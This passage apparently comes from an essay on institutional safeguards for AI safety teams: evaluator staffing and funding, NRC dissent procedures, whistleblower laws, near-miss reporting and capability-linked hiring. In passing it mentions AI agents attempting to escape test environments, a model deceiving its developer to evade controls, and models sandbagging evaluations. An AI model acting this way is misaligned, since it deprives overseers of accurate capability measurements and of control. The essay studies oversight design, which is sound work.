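The minimum staffing rule guarantees that people are present, but they may not be paying attention. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. Other rules therefore limit working hours and require operators to practise emergencies regularly in a simulator and pass simulator tests to keep their licences. A staffing minimum can also become outdated. In 2021, after simulator tests with crews, the NRC approved a plan to run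 up to 12 small reactors of a new design from one control room with only three licensed operators.

Proposals for AI companies usually call for reserving a share of resources for safety. In 2023, researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. That year OpenAI promised a fifth of its existing computing power to its Superalignment team, but people familiar with the team later told reporters that the team never got close to that amount.

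OpenAI's promise covered a fifth of the computing power it had in 2023 and none that it acquired later, so the team's share would have shrunk even if the company had kept the promise. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled every year, the promised amount would have been 7% of the total in 2024, 2% in 2025 and less than 1% in 2026. Promising a fixed share of current computing power avoids this problem, but a company could still meet that promise by relabelling spam filtering as safety research.

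A rule about particular jobs would be easier to check. For example, a company might promise not to release a model until three qualified people who didn't build it have tested it for four weeks. Testers could qualify by having recently found most of the faults planted in a set of models. Managers may provide only the minimum, so it has to be enough even for a model that is difficult to test.

### Money that outlasts the calm

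Outside evaluators need protection from funders who lose interest, and an endowment protects them most. An organisation that costs $10 million a year and spends 4% of its endowment annually needs $250 million. A five-year grant costs only $50 million but may run out in the middle of a lull. A funder could instead add a year to the grant every year, so that the evaluators would always have about five years' notice of closure. None of these arrangements guarantees good work, and an endowment invested mostly in AI companies could collapse along with them.

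Who chooses and pays inspectors also affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors found 7% of factories breaking the limit for particles in smoke, when about 59% were. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

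The experiment changed several things at once, so the improvement may have come partly from the rechecks. It is still good evidence that auditors are more honest when the companies they inspect don't control their work. Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar separation for AI, with evaluators whose funding doesn't come from the companies they evaluate and who can publish what they find.

They also want evaluators to have access that doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation, which may be harder to arrange than funding. METR has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it can test an unreleased model only if the company lets it. A company that wanted an easier evaluation could give METR less time or fewer people to talk to without touching METR's budget.

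### The NRC's procedure for dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two formal procedures for staff who disagree with their managers. They can file a "non-concurrence" while a decision is in draft, or a "differing professional opinion" once the agency has settled on a position. A panel of specialists reviews the differing opinion before a senior manager decides. An NRC directive (2023) lets both employees and contractors use this second procedure. Many federal employees who keep quiet about misconduct do so because they expect nothing to happen, so a guaranteed answer might persuade some of them to speak.

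Few Nuclear Regulatory Commission employees have filed differing professional opinions. The NRC (2014) counted 28 since 2004, or two or three a year, among roughly 3,800 employees. At that rate, an AI safety team of 100 people would file one about every 14 years. Informal conversations settle most disagreements, so a low number doesn't necessarily mean that people are afraid to file.

Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued in 2013 that the plant should shut down until its owner showed it could withstand earthquakes on newly discovered faults. The agency rejected his argument in 2014, and the plant kept running. The agency's procedure had still given him a hearing and left a record that outsiders could examine.

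Surveys about filing such opinions give mixed results. In 2014 the NRC heard from nine of the 12 filers who still worked there. All nine said managers had listened, seven said the process had improved the final decision, and six said they had received an award. The survey left out filers who had left the agency, who may have been the least satisfied. In a survey of the whole agency, 18% of staff thought using the procedure could harm their careers, and another 46% weren't sure.

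The results were much worse in 2016, when everyone who answered a survey said they had been excluded from work and passed over for promotion, according to Utility Dive, though again only a few people took part. In 2000, the agency's inspector general had reviewed the NRC programme and found similar fears, as well as cases that stayed open for years. The procedure therefore survived a long calm, but the belief that using it was risky also persisted.

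It also uses up specialists' time. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) summarises a workshop of former NRC staff who wanted the effort spent on each objection to depend on its importance to safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which organised the workshop, wants faster licensing, and the people it consulted included five former commissioners but only one person listed as an engineer. The former staff still have a point, because a full panel for every minor dispute would leave less time for serious ones.

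Somebody has to judge how serious an objection is before anyone has investigated it, and during a lull, a relaxed manager will probably underestimate it. An AI company could let the objector appeal that judgement to someone who isn't responsible for the launch. Barkett and colleagues propose that companies record every safety objection, answer it in writing and send it to people outside the chain of command that wants to ship.

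### Whistleblower laws for AI staff

Employees may need legal protection if their company ignores its own procedures. In late 2026, two laws apply specifically to AI staff, and a US federal bill would go further than either in some ways.

| | Who is covered | What they can report | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier AI developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | Contractors, most other employees, and disclosures to the press |
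| EU whistleblower rules, which cover the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Dangers that break no EU law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Vague worries, and disclosures to the press |

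SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Staff can report to California's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also offer an anonymous channel and tell the person who made the report each month what the company has done about it.

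SB 53 would usually protect an evaluator at a large developer, but it might not protect an engineer who stumbled on the same danger. Other California law protects employees in general if they report illegal conduct, but that wouldn't help if the danger is legal. SB 53 also doesn't list private evaluators such as METR as recipients of protected reports, so it may not help people in disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissals by October 2026.

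The EU rules protect more kinds of people and require the employer to prove that a dismissal or demotion wasn't retaliation. A contract can't take these rights away. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee could report a company for skipping this work. But an evaluator in San Francisco might have trouble enforcing European rights against an American employer.

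Senator Chuck Grassley's bill would protect whistleblowers nationwide and let those who are fired recover double their lost pay. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Older federal laws protect staff of public companies who report fraud against investors. Someone at Anthropic could use them if the company had misled its shareholders about safety, but not if it had openly decided to take a big risk.

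All these laws apply after someone has found a problem and decided to report it. They don't fund the search for problems, and an employer can respond to them by giving fewer people access to sensitive information.

### Near-miss reporting

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

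NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots was partly a response to this crash. The aviation regulator pays for it but doesn't run it, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports a mistake is protected from penalties only if the report is made within ten days and the mistake wasn't deliberate, criminal or part of an accident.

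Near-miss reports can reveal a growing danger before a serious failure does. Suppose a company has 100 near misses for every serious failure, and its hazard rate doubles from 1% to 2% a year. The chance of at least one serious failure in ten years rises only from 10% to 18%, so serious failures alone probably wouldn't reveal the change. But near misses should rise from about ten in a decade to about 20. If the company investigated whenever it counted 16 or more in a decade, it would catch the doubling 84% of the time, and it would investigate only 5% of the time if the hazard hadn't changed.

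This works only if the small failures have the same causes as the large ones. BP's managers took comfort from a low rate of personal injuries at their Texas City refinery before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. But they could learn very little about the risk of an explosion from the number of falls and cut fingers. Similarly, an AI company that counted rude chatbot replies would learn little about whether its agents might break out of a test environment.

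The number of reports also depends on whether people trust the system. Boeing's confidential channel received 220% more reports a year after the company made it more anonymous and more independent of managers, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. The increase presumably reflected greater trust more than greater danger. A fall in reports can be equally misleading, because staff may have given up on reporting, so companies should investigate individual reports as well as count them.

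AI companies have to report serious incidents, but few near misses. Under SB 53, they must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident, and three require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't seem to have injured anybody, so it would probably have to fit the fourth category to count.

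The EU's AI Act also defines a serious incident mostly by its harm, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies might therefore never report an agent's failed escape attempt to either government. A voluntary system like the one for pilots could collect these cases if it offered companies confidentiality and some protection from penalties. Legislators may hesitate to offer these protections to companies they distrust.

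Labelling an event a near miss can also change how people handle it. NASA didn't declare Starliner's thruster failures a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" while the capsule was in orbit. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety panel, thought a declaration would have made it much clearer who should decide how the crew came home, according to The Space Review. The panel now wants NASA to declare such events promptly.

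### Staffing that follows capability

A company can avoid relying on its incident record by deciding in advance to hire more evaluators as its models become more capable. In a hypothetical example, the company measures the longest hacking task its best model can reliably complete, in days of an expert's work. Each time that length doubles, the hazard rate also doubles, and the company must add ten evaluators.

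| Year | Longest hacking task | Hazard rate | Evaluators required | Chance of no serious failure before this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 1% | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 days | 2% | 20 | 99% |
| 3 | 4 days | 4% | 30 | 97% |
| 4 | 8 days | 8% | 40 | 93% |
| 5 | 16 days | 16% | 50 | 86% |

A competitor starts with ten evaluators and hires more only after a serious failure. It has an 86% chance of reaching the fifth year with no more than ten, even though the hazard is then 16 times its starting level and its managers may feel safer than they did at the start.

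If evaluators take a year to train, the first company has to start hiring for year five in year four, before a model reaches the next level, using a forecast of what its next model will be able to do. If progress is slower than expected, it will have ten people too many for a while, which is much better than having ten too few when a dangerous model is ready.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have policies that require stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of ability. OpenAI decided to slow work on a model in August 2026, but this was only weeks after the break-in, so we can't tell whether such a policy would have been as effective in a calm year. These policies mostly deal with safeguards and releases, so a company could follow them closely while its evaluation team shrank.

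Companies also write the rules themselves and can change them. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Such a promise protects safety work during a lull, but competitive pressure can still weaken that work.

The measurements can also be wrong. An evaluator will underestimate a model if they spend too little time drawing out its best performance, or if the model sandbags by deliberately performing worse than it can. In either case the company wouldn't hire the people who might have discovered the mistake. A second trigger based on the computing power used in training would help, because sandbagging doesn't change that amount. But computing power is only a rough guide to ability, since developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount.

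### When safety offices become the problem

A permanent safety office can become bad at its job without anyone noticing. In 2015, undercover US government testers got fake weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to leaked results. The screening agency had billions of dollars a year and a guaranteed role at every airport, but those protections didn't ensure that it found weapons.

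Safety staff may also defend their own jobs. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that people who run public agencies tend to seek larger budgets whether or not the public benefits. When NASA considered narrowing its technical authority in 2018, it consulted the people who held that authority. Ralph Roe, the chief engineer who then had to carry out the decision, had been the first director of the Engineering and Safety Center. He knew the subject better than almost anyone, but he could hardly have been neutral.

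Safety staff can also block useful work. Dulac and colleagues listed rejecting safe decisions and causing excessive delay among the four main ways NASA's new authority could fail, because both would turn the rest of the agency against it. If an AI company's evaluators hold up every release for trivial reasons, managers will look for ways around them and may ignore them when the evaluators find a serious problem.

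Regular review dates are one way to protect a safety team during a lull. Texas law abolishes most state agencies on a set date, usually after 12 years, unless the legislature votes to keep them, and dozens have closed this way. Automatic abolition would be dangerous for an AI safety team because the vote could fall during a lull, when managers are most likely to let the team go. It would be safer for the team to continue unless the board gives written reasons for closing it, based on evidence other than the number of quiet years.

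Performance tests can supply this evidence. If the team had to find at least 21 of 30 planted faults at each review, a team that normally finds 80% of such faults would pass 94% of the time, while one that finds only half would pass 2% of the time. Because a team could pass by objecting to everything, the board should also look at how many days each warning delayed a release and what investigators found afterwards.

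The company should keep its evaluation posts even if the team fails the test. If the team has become stale, the board can replace its leader, retrain its members or hire different people, and then test them again. If the team passes but costs too much, the board can try running the same tests with fewer evaluators before cutting any posts permanently. Someone outside the company should choose the faults used in the test, because the team wants an easy test and a manager looking for savings may want an impossible one.
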